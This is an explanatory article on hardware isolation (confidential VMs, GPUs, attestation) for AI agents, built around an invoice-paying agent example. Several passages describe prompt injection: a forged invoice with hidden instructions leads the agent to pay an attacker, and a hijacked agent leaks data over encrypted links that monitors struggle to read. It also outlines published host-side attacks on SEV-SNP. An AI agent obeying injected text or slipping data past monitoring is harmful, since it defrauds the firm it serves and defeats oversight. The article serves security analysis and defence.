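# Hardware isolation for AI agents: which attackers it stops and which it leaves

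## What is a hardware-isolated environment, and what does "in scope" mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads messages and files, decides on a next step, calls other programs to carry it out, and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent that works for a firm needs the firm's passwords, keys and private data, and it often runs on a machine owned by someone else, usually a cloud company. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the machine can read and change everything on it, including the agent.

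Confidential computing is a group of processor features that aim to take this power away. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory and code the rest of the computer, even its operating system, should be unable to read or change. The first formal TEE standard dates from 2006, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French state cybersecurity agency. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the technology as applied to agents, cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The industry body that promotes the technology released the poll, so the figures deserve some caution.

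How much a TEE protects an agent depends on who is attacking. It can block a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, but it does nothing to stop a stranger who emails the agent a forged invoice.

### Threat models

A security threat model lists the assets to protect (here data, keys and software), the attackers, the powers each attacker has, and the assumptions that must hold for the defence to work. An attack is *in scope* if the designers claim to defend against it, though it may still succeed because of a flaw in the chip. The designers make no such claim about out-of-scope attacks, which may be cheap and common.

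*Annex C Threat Model* (2026) is a fairly complete example, written by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, for a draft scheme that keeps checking a TEE while it runs. Its attackers include a rogue employee of the cloud company, another customer on the same physical machine, an insider with valid credentials to deploy software, and an outsider on the network. Between them, they have full control of the host (the physical machine with its system software), the hypervisor (the program on the host that creates and schedules virtual machines), the network and the disks. They are not given the ability to open up the processor, break AES-256 encryption or forge the hardware's signatures. MITRE also assumes that the processor works as its maker specified, that the signing keys have not leaked, and that the computer doing the checking is itself secure. If one of these assumptions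 fails, the guarantees that depend on it fail too. MITRE says it has not yet tested its proposed defences against a working implementation.

*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that kernel developers traditionally trusted the hardware, the firmware and the program that starts the system. They defended against ordinary programs on the machine and people on the network. Confidential computing adds a "misbehaving host", which sits on the same machine and controls the guest system's communication with most of the hardware. Reshetova and Bilbao note that the host need not be malicious. The aim is to shrink the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A hypervisor is a large program with many possible bugs, so a customer benefits from no longer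 depending on it, even if the cloud company is honest.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a firm hands its accounts payable to an agent. The agent reads the firm's email, picks out the invoices, compares them with past orders and pays those that match. A software company, the service author, wrote the agent and keeps it up to date. A cloud company, the operator, runs the machines. The agent runs in a protected virtual machine, and its model runs on a protected graphics processor attached to that machine.

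| Part | In the invoice agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text and chooses the next step | Its developer trained it; the service author picks the version |
| Harness | Ordinary software that builds the prompts, keeps the memory and carries out tool calls | The service author |
| Memory | Old emails, a list of suppliers, notes from earlier runs | The harness writes it, partly from text that outsiders sent |
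| Credentials | A mailbox password and a key for making payments | The firm and its bank issue them and can revoke them |
| Tools | The mail server, the accounts database, the bank's payment interface | Whoever runs each of those services |
| Machine | Servers, hypervisor, network, disks | The operator |

An agent's credentials can give the machine's operator authority that the operator was not meant to have. In *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2026) gives the example of a system administrator who can read the memory of the chief financial officer's agent. The administrator does not normally have the officer's authority, but can take the agent's private key and with it every power the officer delegated, which could include unlimited charges on the company's credit card. Bursell directs the consortium that promotes the technology, and he does not discuss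 text that misleads an agent, but his argument about the administrator is sound and applies to a firm's own data centre as much as to a rented one.

An outsider can influence an agent even if everyone in the table's right-hand column is honest. In an ordinary web service, fixed code decides what happens and does not treat incoming data as instructions. In an agent, according to Forough and colleagues, the model is the control plane, the part that decides which tool to call next, and it bases that decision on the text it is given. That text includes a supplier's invoice, so anyone who can email the firm can try to steer the agent. When the model treats text it reads as instructions, against its user's wishes, that text is called a prompt injection.

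### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines, confidential GPUs and microVMs

Vendors and engineers speak of "isolated" environments without always saying which side they protect from the other. It matters a good deal here.

An enclave is a TEE that holds part of a single program, and the best-known design is Intel's SGX. The programmer splits the application into a sensitive part, which runs in encrypted memory, and a part that handles calls to the operating system. The isolation keeps the host out of the enclave. The enclave contains little code, so the TCB is small enough to review, but splitting an existing program is laborious. Forough and colleagues consider SGX better suited to guarding a few sensitive components than a whole agent. SGX also cannot extend its protection to a graphics processor. Intel's upcoming Diamond Rapids server chips will be the last to support SGX, with security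 updates into the early 2030s, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine run entirely as a TEE, for example with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The host's hypervisor still starts it, schedules it and can shut it down, but should be unable to read its memory, because the processor encrypts that memory and controls access to it. Existing software runs in a CVM without changes, which suits agents because a harness tends to consist of many ordinary libraries. The drawback is a bigger TCB, since a complete operating system is inside the protected area. According to ANSSI, the cloud company also often supplies some of the protected code, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and customers frequently cannot inspect it.

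A large language model needs a graphics processor (GPU), which a CVM alone does not protect. Like the CVM, a confidential GPU guards against the host. It protects its own memory and its link to the CVM, so prompts and the model's working data stay protected after they leave the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 offers this, and newer chips are starting to. The same Consortium newsletter reports that Google Cloud has made confidential machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs generally available.

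A microVM, by contrast, is a small ordinary virtual machine that confines the code inside it, so an agent that runs a destructive command damages only that machine. The operator can still read everything inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a reply to the US standards agency's questions about agent security, recommends combining both kinds of isolation. Kata Containers, an open-source sandbox, would shield the host from the agent, and Confidential Containers would shield the agent's credentials and data from the host. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) also uses "microVMs" for the small confidential VMs that Confidential Containers creates, so a buyer who sees the word on a product page has to ask whether the host can read the memory.

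### What the Consortium promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium is a Linux Foundation project that brings together chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. Its definitions are the usual reference point. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that gives "a level of assurance" of three properties:

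- data confidentiality: unauthorized entities cannot view data while it is in use in the TEE;
- data integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter that data;
- code integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs there.

The unauthorized entities may include other programs on the host, its operating system and hypervisor, administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. The Consortium's definition of confidential computing also requires attestation. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what software a TEE holds and how it is configured, which a remote party can check before handing over secrets. A firm that uses CVMs without ever checking an attestation gets some protection, but according to the Consortium's 2026 paper, it is not yet doing confidential computing.

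The text is version 1.3, dated November 2022, so its scope lists predate the present generation of agents. It is still the version listed in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *White Papers & Reports*, and the Consortium's 2026 paper refers readers to it. In October 2026, a white paper on agents was finished and awaiting release.

| Kind of attack | Scope | What the Consortium has in mind |
|---|---|---|
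| Software | In | Attacks on the host's firmware, operating system, hypervisor and other software, and on workloads of any party |
| Protocol | In | Attacks on attestation, or on the transport of software and data into the TEE |
| Cryptographic | In | Weaknesses that emerge in ciphers over time, including through quantum computing |
| Basic physical | In | Reading chilled memory chips, monitoring buses and caches, plugging attack devices into ports |
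| Basic supply-chain | In | Gross changes to the hardware, such as an added debugging port |
| Sophisticated physical | Out | Long or invasive access: scraping chips, electron-microscope probes |
| Hardware supply-chain | Out | Tampering while the chip is made or its keys are generated |
| Availability | Out | Denial of service |

Even for in-scope attacks, the Consortium aims only to reduce the platform owner's access to data and code in a TEE until that route is no longer an "economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is viable depends on the attacker. The Consortium acknowledges that intelligence services and some academic institutions may weigh the expense differently, and that there is no "absolute security". Stealing the invoice agent's payment key probably does not justify months of laboratory work if the thief gains access to only one small firm's account. But the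 same server may hold the keys of a thousand such firms, which could make the attack worthwhile.

The Consortium discusses side channels (leaks through timing, memory-access patterns or power use) separately. It says that data confidentiality assumes there are no side channels, but notes that researchers have broken this assumption for certain TEEs. It divides responsibility for the remedy among the chip vendor, other suppliers and the application's developers. It also acknowledges that the scope is unclear for some attacks, particularly replay and rollback attacks (feeding a system old messages or an old state), which some vendors count as in scope and others do not.

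Sources disagree about whether physical attacks are in scope. The Consortium puts the monitoring of a memory bus in scope. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and MITRE relies on the cloud company's physical security to prevent them. Yet *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is more protection than the chip makers themselves promise.

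### A program misled by its own input

Neither of the Consortium's lists mentions attacks that deceive a program through its input. For example, a forged invoice might reach the firm's mailbox with a note that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent might pay the new account. The firm would lose the money even though all three properties held throughout. No unauthorized party would have viewed the data in the TEE. The data would also count as unaltered, since the email came through the mailbox the firm had told the agent to read. The agent would still be running the code the service author loaded.

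The forged invoice fits poorly under "software attacks", even though that entry covers attacks on workloads, because the three properties concern interference by unauthorized entities and a forged invoice needs no such interference. The Consortium has since ruled out this reading more or less directly. Its 2026 paper describes the technology as focused on threats "external to the workload" and as offering no protection against vulnerabilities introduced inside the TEE.

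MITRE puts "Data-Only / Logic Attacks" out of scope and gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the program runs them. ANSSI uses the same example and says confidential computing will not protect an application with that kind of vulnerability. Prompt injection is similar in that the attacker also sends data through a legitimate channel and the program treats it as a command.

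Researchers who work on agent software have written threat models that are nearly the reverse of those used for hardware isolation. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, trusts the hardware and the host's operating system, excludes hardware side channels, and concentrates on injected text, poisoned knowledge sources and tampered memory. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that grants agents narrow permissions, assumes that an attacker may control the files, web pages and tool results a model sees, and even the model's output. It tries to limit what the model can do if such text changes its plan, but doesn't claim to prevent the change. Each tradition takes for granted roughly what the other tries to defend, so a firm that adopts only one kind of threat model will miss many of the attackers the other covers.

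### Four classes of attacker

Forough and colleagues combine the two sides in one model. They distinguish four classes of adversary and state what confidential computing can contribute against each. The third column applies their scheme to the invoice agent.

| Attacker | Powers | Example | What the hardware contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Runs no privileged software; crafts inputs and watches visible behaviour | Emails an invoice with hidden instructions | Keeps data inside the TEE from the host; does not stop the instructions from working |
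| Compromised co-tenant | Runs a workload on the same machine, without access to the hypervisor | Another cloud customer measures the timing of a shared cache | Partial: better isolation than an ordinary virtual machine, weak against side channels |
| Malicious infrastructure operator | Controls the hypervisor, cloud management, scheduling and storage snapshots | An administrator searches memory for the payment key | Confidentiality inside the TEE and integrity of the loaded code; no guarantee of availability |
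| Compromised agent | Controls one or more agents in a chain; forges messages and plants false context | A supplier's hijacked agent confirms an order that nobody placed | Proof of which software is talking; no proof that it is honest |

The hardware was designed to protect against the infrastructure operator. Forough and colleagues call the operator the primary adversary of confidential computing, and ANSSI likewise finds the technology's core value in resisting an untrusted hypervisor. Forough and colleagues write that confidential computing directly addresses this attacker, assuming the hardware behaves as specified. ANSSI, looking at a decade of published breaks, concludes that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear such an administrator to choose another provider or use their own machines, but still recommends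 CVMs as an extra layer of defence.

Forough and colleagues say they list the attacker classes in order of increasing strength, but the order is debatable. A compromised agent has far less control over the machine than the operator does, and the external attacker has the fewest powers but is the one whose main method of attack the hardware does not stop. Classes can also merge during a single attack. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on scientific supercomputers, describes a "hijacked authorized agent" that holds valid credentials but has been subverted by injected text. It sends data to a model provider through encrypted connections that monitoring tools struggle to interpret. Similarly, an outsider with no privileges who uses a forged invoice to take over the invoice agent then controls a program that can make payments.

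The table leaves out some attackers. ANSSI's list also has four entries, but only the neighbouring tenant and the malicious administrator match the table. The other two are the chip's manufacturer or its suppliers, and somebody with physical access to the server. Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk and deal with the manufacturer by assuming that the hardware's root of trust is sound. The *Technology brief* from the Swiss government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) explains that once the operator has no access, the customer has to trust the hardware supplier.

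Neither list includes the service author. Forough and colleagues assume that the code inside the TEE is the code the customer intends to trust, and they acknowledge that a model or program with a back door added beforehand will pass attestation and run as written. The closest match is MITRE's insider, who has valid credentials and deploys altered software. In the invoice agent example, the software company and the developers of every library the agent uses have code running next to the payment key.

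## How does the hardware keep out a cloud operator or a compromised hypervisor?

Suppose an attacker controls the hypervisor on the server that runs the invoice agent and wants to steal the payment key. The attacker may be a dishonest administrator or an outsider who got in through a bug. The harness needs the key in readable form whenever it pays an invoice, so a copy sits in the virtual machine's memory.

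An attacker who controls the hypervisor can easily steal the key from an ordinary virtual machine (the guest). The hypervisor allocates physical memory in 4-kilobyte pages and keeps the table that maps the guest's addresses to physical memory. The attacker uses the table to find the agent's pages, copies them and searches the copy for the key. Software inside the guest cannot detect this. Encrypting the disk and network traffic does not help, because the harness has already decrypted the data it is using in memory.

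### Memory encryption

On a CVM the attacker can make the same attempt, but with AMD's SEV-SNP the copy contains only ciphertext. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) explains that each virtual machine has its own AES key, generated by a hardware random number generator and kept in registers that software cannot read. According to AMD's guidance on ciphertext visibility, the keys sit in the chip's memory controllers, and a controller uses a key only for accesses by the virtual machine it belongs to. The hypervisor therefore gets ciphertext when it reads an address that the agent can read decrypted. The payment key might also be in a processor register when the hypervisor interrupts the guest, so the processor encrypts the guest's registers before it hands over control.

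The encryption works on 16-byte blocks and mixes in the physical address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor that keeps watching a block can tell when its content changes and when it changes back. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) recovered kernel memory, cryptographic keys and user passwords by re-encrypting guest data at memory locations they chose.

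AMD now offers a feature called ciphertext hiding, which, when enabled, makes the host read a constant value instead of the ciphertext, as a 2025 patch description on the Linux kernel mailing list explains. The feature arrived with Zen 5 processors, according to AMD's security notice *SNPeek*. The operator has to switch it on, so customers on newer chips with default settings may still be exposing ciphertext to the host, as may those on older chips.

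### AMD's page-ownership table

An attacker who cannot read memory may still gain something by writing to it. For example, after the harness marks an invoice as paid, the attacker could write back a copy of the encrypted page saved a minute earlier. The guest would decrypt the old page, find the invoice unpaid and pay it again. AMD's 2016 and 2017 versions were designed for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", and were not built to withstand such replays. SEV-SNP's threat model includes a malicious hypervisor, possibly working with the host's firmware, drivers and attached devices. SEV-SNP is designed to ensure that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

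The processor enforces the rule with a Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every page of memory that virtual machines may use. The entry records the page's owner and the guest address where the page belongs. The owner can be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine, or AMD's Secure Processor, a separate processor on the chip that runs AMD's own firmware. Before any write, the hardware translates the address, looks up the entry and refuses the write if the writer is not the owner, so the attacker cannot put the old copy of the invoice page back into memory. The hardware doesn't check the hypervisor's reads because AMD relies on encryption there, so the hypervisor can still see ciphertext on machines without the newer feature.

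An attacker can also change the address translation so that the guest's address leads to a different physical page. The attacker must first assign the new page to the guest, and the hardware then marks that page as not validated. Only the guest can validate a page, so the guest gets an exception when it next uses the address. A well-written guest validates each address once, usually while it boots, so it can treat the exception as an attack and shut down. This part of the protection depends on the guest's kernel handling validation and the exception correctly, and AMD counts the guest among the trusted components.

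SEV-SNP can also divide a guest into up to four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). VMPL-0 is the highest, and the hypervisor is outside all of them. Software at a higher level sets which pages a lower level may read, write or execute, and the processor enforces these permissions through the same table. A small security program at VMPL-0 can therefore be protected from the large operating system below it.

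### Intel's trusted module

Intel places its own software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guest. According to *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation, the module runs in a special processor mode and in a reserved range of memory. The hypervisor has to call the module to create or run a protected guest. The encryption keys for private memory work only in the special mode, so a hypervisor that tries to read the payment key cannot decrypt it.

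The module also maintains the page tables for the guest's private memory, so the hypervisor must request mapping changes from the module and cannot edit the tables itself. The guest must accept each page before using it, much as an AMD guest validates its pages.

Because the hypervisor can no longer read the guest's registers, the guest takes over some of the hypervisor's work. Certain instructions, such as those that address a device, now raise an exception in the guest. The guest's kernel handles the exception and passes the host only the data the host needs.

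In its TDX white paper, Intel draws the trust boundary around the processor, the TDX module and a few other Intel components. The administrator, the host's operating system and hypervisor, the BIOS and attached devices are outside it. Intel supplies and signs the module, but the operator can load a newer version while guests are running. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a running guest should see almost no effect from the update, apart from a changed version number in its attestations.

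### Breaks by a malicious host

Researchers have broken SEV-SNP several times from the position of a malicious host, the attacker it was designed to stop. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) attacked the initial setup of the Reverse Map Table. The table's own entries protect it, but only once they exist. AMD leaves the setup to the Secure Processor, and the weakness lies in this phase.

Another attack from ETH Zurich, Fabricked, exploits how the chip's internal interconnect routes memory accesses during boot. It needs only software and gives the host full read and write access to a guest's memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. SEV-SNP ties the key that signs attestations to the firmware version, so a customer can insist on patched firmware. But Fabricked can also forge attestations,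 which would undermine that check on a vulnerable machine.

These results support ANSSI's warning about targeted attacks by an administrator. A merely curious administrator, or one who dumps memory with a standard tool, would still get nothing useful. The examples all concern AMD, but that is no reason to think TDX is safer.

### Bringing the GPU inside

The invoice agent's emails also pass through a GPU, where the model runs. By default, a CVM treats all attached devices, including GPUs, as untrusted and blocks them from reading its private pages. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes how a CVM and a GPU can establish mutual trust, using an AMD CVM and an NVIDIA H100.

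The CVM first checks an attestation from the GPU, which covers its identity, its firmware version and whether it supports confidential computing. The two then open a session under SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware components. Each proves its identity with a certificate rooted in the hardware, and they agree on session keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret even if others can read their messages. They then encrypt everything that travels between the CVM's memory and the GPU's. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside this channel, including any from the host. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can copy the traffic but sees only ciphertext.

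Bodea and colleagues measured how much this protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Throughput fell by less than 3%, though they sent only one request per second, a light load that may hide some of the slowdown. The wait for the first word of an answer grew from about 23 milliseconds in an ordinary virtual machine to about 32 in a CVM, nearly all of it in the inference step. That increase would hardly affect an agent that spends seconds on each step.

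The H100 figures may not carry over to newer machines. NVIDIA markets the H100's successor, Blackwell, as encrypting data in the link hardware and protecting the direct connections between GPUs, which models too large for one chip need.

### What the host still controls

The hardware hides the guest's memory and registers from the host, but the guest still relies on the host for nearly everything else. Reshetova and Bilbao sort the resulting threats to a guest's Linux kernel into a four-part matrix but don't discuss remedies.

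A misbehaving host can change the guest's configuration at startup because it supplies the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the kernel's command line. Altered versions of these could leak the payment key. Encryption cannot prevent this, because a CVM starts from the host's unencrypted image. AMD's Secure Processor records a measurement of that image, including where each page goes in memory. The firm should treat the whole image as untrusted until attestation has confirmed it, and should keep secrets out of it.

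The host also carries all data between the guest and its devices. Network packets and disk blocks pass through shared pages, which the guest leaves unprotected so that the host can reach them. The host can therefore read the data, alter it or replace it with an older version. AMD tells customers to use protocols such as HTTPS for network traffic and to encrypt the whole disk. The invoice agent's connection to the bank is safe from the operator if the harness encrypts it properly. If the service author had left the mailbox connection unencrypted, the operator could read every invoice without attacking the CVM.

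The third threat is malformed input, where the host sends a value that the guest's kernel does not expect, to try to trigger a bug and gain control inside the guest. In AMD's example, an operating system queries the processor's features when it starts, and the hypervisor normally supplies the answers, including the size of a certain save area. If the hypervisor gives too small a number, the guest sets aside too little memory, and the processor then writes past the end of it. SEV-SNP can have its Secure Processor check the hypervisor's answers. The threat remains wherever a driver inside the guest reads from shared memory. Programmers often wrote older drivers on the assumption that the host could be trusted.

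Malicious input, the last of the four, is correctly formed but chosen to do harm. Reshetova and Bilbao mention the time of day and the randomness that the guest uses to generate keys. A wrong clock might lead the invoice agent to accept an expired certificate or pay a bill weeks early. Predictable randomness is worse, because it could let the host guess the keys that protect the agent's connections. The host can also do harm by interrupting the guest at a chosen moment.

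*WeSee* (2024) used such input to break SEV-SNP completely. A guest normally receives a certain exception when it needs the hypervisor's help, and its kernel responds by exchanging data with the host. In the attack, the host injects this exception when no help is needed and supplies carefully chosen values. The guest's own handler acts on them, which lets the attacker read and write the guest's memory and run code in the guest. AMD had already described two optional modes that restrict which interrupts and exceptions a hypervisor may inject. Both require support from the guest's software, so a CVM may not use them even if the chip offers them.

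### Why availability is excluded

The host also controls when the guest runs, how much memory it gets and whether its packets reach the outside network, so it can deny the invoice agent resources or switch it off. Reshetova and Bilbao exclude such denial of service from their threat model because the host keeps full control of these resources. Intel likewise writes that protecting a guest from denial of service by the host is not an objective of TDX.

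Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the data, but it cannot guarantee that a program will run, because someone who controls the power supply can always stop the machine.

AMD distinguishes two kinds of availability and guarantees only the first, that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine and end a guest without the guest's consent. Cloud companies need this power because otherwise a customer could refuse to give back a rented server. The second kind, a minimum running time for the guest, would be hard to combine with the first.

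An outage usually delays the firm's payments, which the firm can handle with a contract or a second provider. A badly timed stop can cost more, because if the host halts the machine after the bank has accepted a payment but before the harness has recorded it, the agent may pay again when it restarts. Ordinary software protects against this, for example by giving each payment a number that the bank will accept only once.

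### Omega: many agents in one CVM

A company with thousands of agents could give each its own confidential virtual machine (CVM). Bodea and colleagues found that each CVM took about 18 seconds to boot, against 6.5 for an ordinary virtual machine. SEV-SNP also supports only about 500 CVMs per server. In the team's simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, with request timings taken from real traffic on Microsoft's cloud, the slowest 1% of requests waited 38 seconds or more to start when each agent had its own CVM. That was over 22 times as long as with containers, the lightweight packages that share one operating system.

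Their alternative, Omega, puts many agents into a single CVM and uses AMD's privilege levels to divide it:

- VMPL-0 holds a small monitor, which measures the other software as it starts and sets the permissions of the lower levels.
- VMPL-1 holds the platform and an orchestrator. They start the agents, manage storage and the GPU, and check each tool call against the user's rules.
- VMPL-2 holds the agents and the service that runs the model. An agent here has no direct access to the network or the disk and has to go through the platform.

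Omega assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler. The attacker can also replay and forge messages and exploit weaknesses in the model's behaviour. Omega treats outside models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them, and then assumes that they behave as measured. It does not defend against physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, such as an operator observing the timing of the invoice agent's memory accesses.

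If each agent has its own CVM, the processor keeps the agents apart with different keys. In Omega, the agents share a CVM and all run at VMPL-2, and page tables set up by the platform keep each agent out of the others' memory. Sharing a CVM doesn't change the hardware barrier against the operator, but it means a bug in the platform could expose every agent in the CVM.

Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than booting a CVM. Idle agents used less than a tenth of the memory that separate CVMs needed. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as shopping and managing accounts on copies of real websites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate CVMs. Omega was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers. Checking the measurements adds 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 seconds for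 the model, though Omega can store and reuse most of these results.

Bodea and colleagues ran these tests on a prototype without the privilege-level isolation or the trusted boot. They timed a switch between levels separately, at about a hundredth of a millisecond, and estimate that switching would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time. This speed estimate is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the isolation works, and no one has yet measured a version of Omega with all three levels in place.

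### When the operator is the customer or the device

The operator can also be the firm itself. Suppose it runs the invoice agent on its own servers, because it does not want its accounts to leave the building, but licenses the model from a developer who keeps the weights secret. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the product. The developer now has to worry that the firm's administrators will copy them, and the same hardware that protected the firm's data from a cloud company can prevent this.

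In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for this kind of deployment, the model provider delivers encrypted weights, and a key-release authority gives the decryption key only to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) whose attestation matches the provider's policy.

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved workload | The firm's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
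| Enterprise data owner | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Readable weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Availability and launching the CVM correctly | Readable weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Application or agent developer | Application behaviour, authorization and logging under the data owner's policy | Readable weights and the model provider's keys |
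| Key-release authority | Enforcing and auditing the release policy | Administration of the host or CVM, by default |

In this example the firm is both the data owner and the platform operator, and neither role allows it to see the weights. It also takes on a risk, because the model provider supplies the contents of the CVM, and NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the provider among the dangers the hardware does not cover. The firm cannot look into the running CVM to see what happens to its invoices. But it still controls the network outside, so it can restrict where the CVM sends data, and it can ask for a review of the source code before agreeing to the arrangement.

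On a phone or laptop, the hardware must keep out the device's own operating system instead of a cloud operator. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that run entirely on such a device. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the counterpart of SEV-SNP and TDX for Arm processors. The system puts the agent's code, the model and each third-party application into separate CVMs, which check one another's attestations before exchanging data through shared memory that the operating system cannot access. The firmware that enforces the boundaries has about 27,000 lines of code, while the hypervisor it removes from the TCB has about 300,000.

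AgenTEE protects the companies whose software is on the device more than it protects the device's owner. It protects the model's weights, the agent's prompts and code, and the applications' credentials, all of which the owner may be trying to copy. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices. The user types requests into an ordinary app, which passes them to the protected agent, so a compromised operating system could read each request before it reaches the agent. If the firm's bookkeeper ran the invoice agent this way on an infected laptop, the malware could see whatever the bookkeeper typed, but it should not be able to take a payment key that a bank had delivered directly to a CVM.

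No commercial hardware with Arm's architecture existed when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used a prototype version on a small development board. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models. The median response time over nine queries was at most 5.14% longer than when the parts ran as ordinary processes. With the smaller model, the chatbot took 98 seconds to answer instead of 93. Both times were long because the board ran the model without a GPU. The relative slowdown may well be similar on a phone, but when a GPU runs the model, protecting the GPU and its link will add further overhead.

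## How does anyone know that the right software is running inside?

The operator supplies the image that a CVM starts from, so it could add a program that copies the payment key. Memory encryption would protect that program just as it protects the agent. The firm therefore uses attestation to check what is in the CVM before handing over the key.

### From boot to payment key

*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of attestation at the large cloud companies, uses the role names from the internet standard for attestation. An attester, here the CVM, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with known good values, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Suppose the firm keeps the payment key on a small key server in its own office, and this server acts as both verifier and relying party.

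The evidence starts with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. When a CVM starts, AMD's Secure Processor hashes the memory pages of the starting image to produce a hash called the measurement.

According to Eisoldt and colleagues, this measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts everything else. The host's software can extend it by writing hashes of the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial RAM disk (a temporary file system for booting) into a table inside the firmware. The Secure Processor measures the firmware together with the table. The firmware then hashes each component as it loads and checks the hash against the table. This check fails if the operator supplies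 a different kernel, and the measurement changes if the operator also edits the table to match that kernel.

Later stages can continue the chain. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the initial RAM disk contains a hash of the main file system, and software in that file system checks each application package before loading it. For the invoice agent, the chain should cover the harness, its libraries, its configuration and the model. A change to any of these files then either changes the evidence or stops the boot.

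Intel's TDX records later stages separately. One register holds the measurement of the initial firmware, and four others hold measurements that software adds as the machine boots and runs. Software cannot write to these four registers directly. It can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the new component)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that loads late cannot remove its own entry.

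With the measurement in place, the key server and the CVM go through five steps:

1. The key server sends the CVM a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The CVM generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory. It asks the Secure Processor for a report and passes along a hash of the nonce and the public key.
3. The Secure Processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the hash from the CVM, the firmware versions and the CVM's security settings. It derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and from the firmware versions. AMD issues a certificate for that key, which leads back to AMD's root key.
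4. The key server checks the signature and certificates, the firmware versions, the settings and the hash. It also compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects for the release that the firm approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the payment key with the CVM's public key and sends it. The operator carries the message but cannot read it, because only the software in that CVM has the private key.

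The firm needs all of the checks in step four, because each one blocks a different attack.

| Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | The operator writes its own report for a machine that has no protection |
| Firmware version | The operator runs the right software on old firmware with a published flaw and reads the payment key from memory |
| Security settings | The operator starts the right software in a debugging mode that lets the host read its memory |
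| Measurement | The operator adds a program that copies the key, and nobody notices the unfamiliar measurement |
| Nonce | A thief who once broke into a CVM and stole its private key presents the old report again and receives the current payment key |
| Public key | The operator forwards a genuine report from a genuine CVM but attaches its own public key |
| Revocation lists | A release that the service author has withdrawn, or a certificate that AMD has revoked, still passes |

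The firm should set its own minimum firmware version, because a vendor may be slow to mark a flawed platform as untrustworthy. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable platforms still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A thief who extracts a chip's signing key can forge the whole report, which is one reason physical attacks on servers matter.

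### What the public clouds let a customer check

To follow these steps, the firm needs a measurement that covers the agent and a reference value it can calculate itself. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in March 2025 and found that none fully provided both.

| Service in March 2025 | Fresh report directly from the hardware | What the measurements cover | Can the customer reproduce them? |
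|---|---|---|---|
| Azure CVM, AMD | No | Initial firmware; later stages through Microsoft's software | No, closed source |
| Azure confidential containers, AMD | Yes | Microsoft's base system and a hash of the customer's container policy | Not for the base system, which is closed source |
| AWS CVM, AMD | Yes | Firmware only | Yes, open source |
| Google CVM, AMD | Yes | Firmware only | No, closed source |
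| Google CVM, Intel | Yes | Firmware, operating system and later stages | Not for the firmware, which is closed source and records the later stages |

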